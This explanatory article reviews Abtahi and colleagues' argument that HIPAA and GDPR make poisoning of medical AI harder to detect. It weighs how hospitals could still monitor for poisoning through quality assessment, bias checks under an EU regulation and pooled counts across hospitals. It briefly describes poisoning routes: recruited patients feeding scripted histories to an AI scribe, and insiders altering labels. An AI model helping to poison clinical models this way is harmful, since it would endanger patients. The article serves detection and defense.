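Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, mainly the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), make poisoning harder to detect. Their clearest example is an attack in which recruited patients recite scripted histories to an AI scribe. Discovering that hundreds of people told similar stories requires comparing their records. Privacy law restricts such comparisons without consent or another legal basis, and the evidence needed to justify a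 comparison may come only from the comparison itself. Abtahi and colleagues add that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

However, Abtahi and colleagues concede that both laws allow data use for health care operations and legitimate security interests. A hospital would need a formal monitoring protocol, documented reasons and safeguards against discrimination. They call these requirements "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", and say that their reading of the law is not legal advice. In their abstract, they state more firmly that privacy rules substantially delay detection, but they didn't measure any delays.

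The argument is weaker for most other attacks. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for quality assessment without asking each patient, and its security rule requires the hospital to protect electronic records from improper changes. Calculating a model's sensitivity by age group does not involve a decision about any individual, so the GDPR's limits on automated decisions hardly apply. To investigate an insider who changed labels, a hospital can start with its log of staff edits.

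EU Regulation 2026/1744 now also allows hospitals that use high-risk AI, as well as its developers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Checking patient groups for bias could also expose targeted poisoning. But the hospital must show that other data wouldn't be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. The limit on sharing could prevent two hospitals from comparing individual records, and deletion could remove evidence of an attack.

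Hospitals can run many checks together without sharing individual records. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same model and each confirms one cancer a year in a small patient group. A single hospital would need 20 years to collect the 20 cancers in the earlier example, but together they would have them in one year. For each group, a hospital would send only the number of confirmed cancers and the number the model found. Such small counts can still identify a patient, so the hospitals would need to agree on who may see them.

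The European Health Data Space, a planned system for linking health data across the EU's 27 member states, could support such comparisons on a larger scale. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that privacy protections there could delay detecting an attack by 12 to 24 months, but suggest that differences between countries could help expose one. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.
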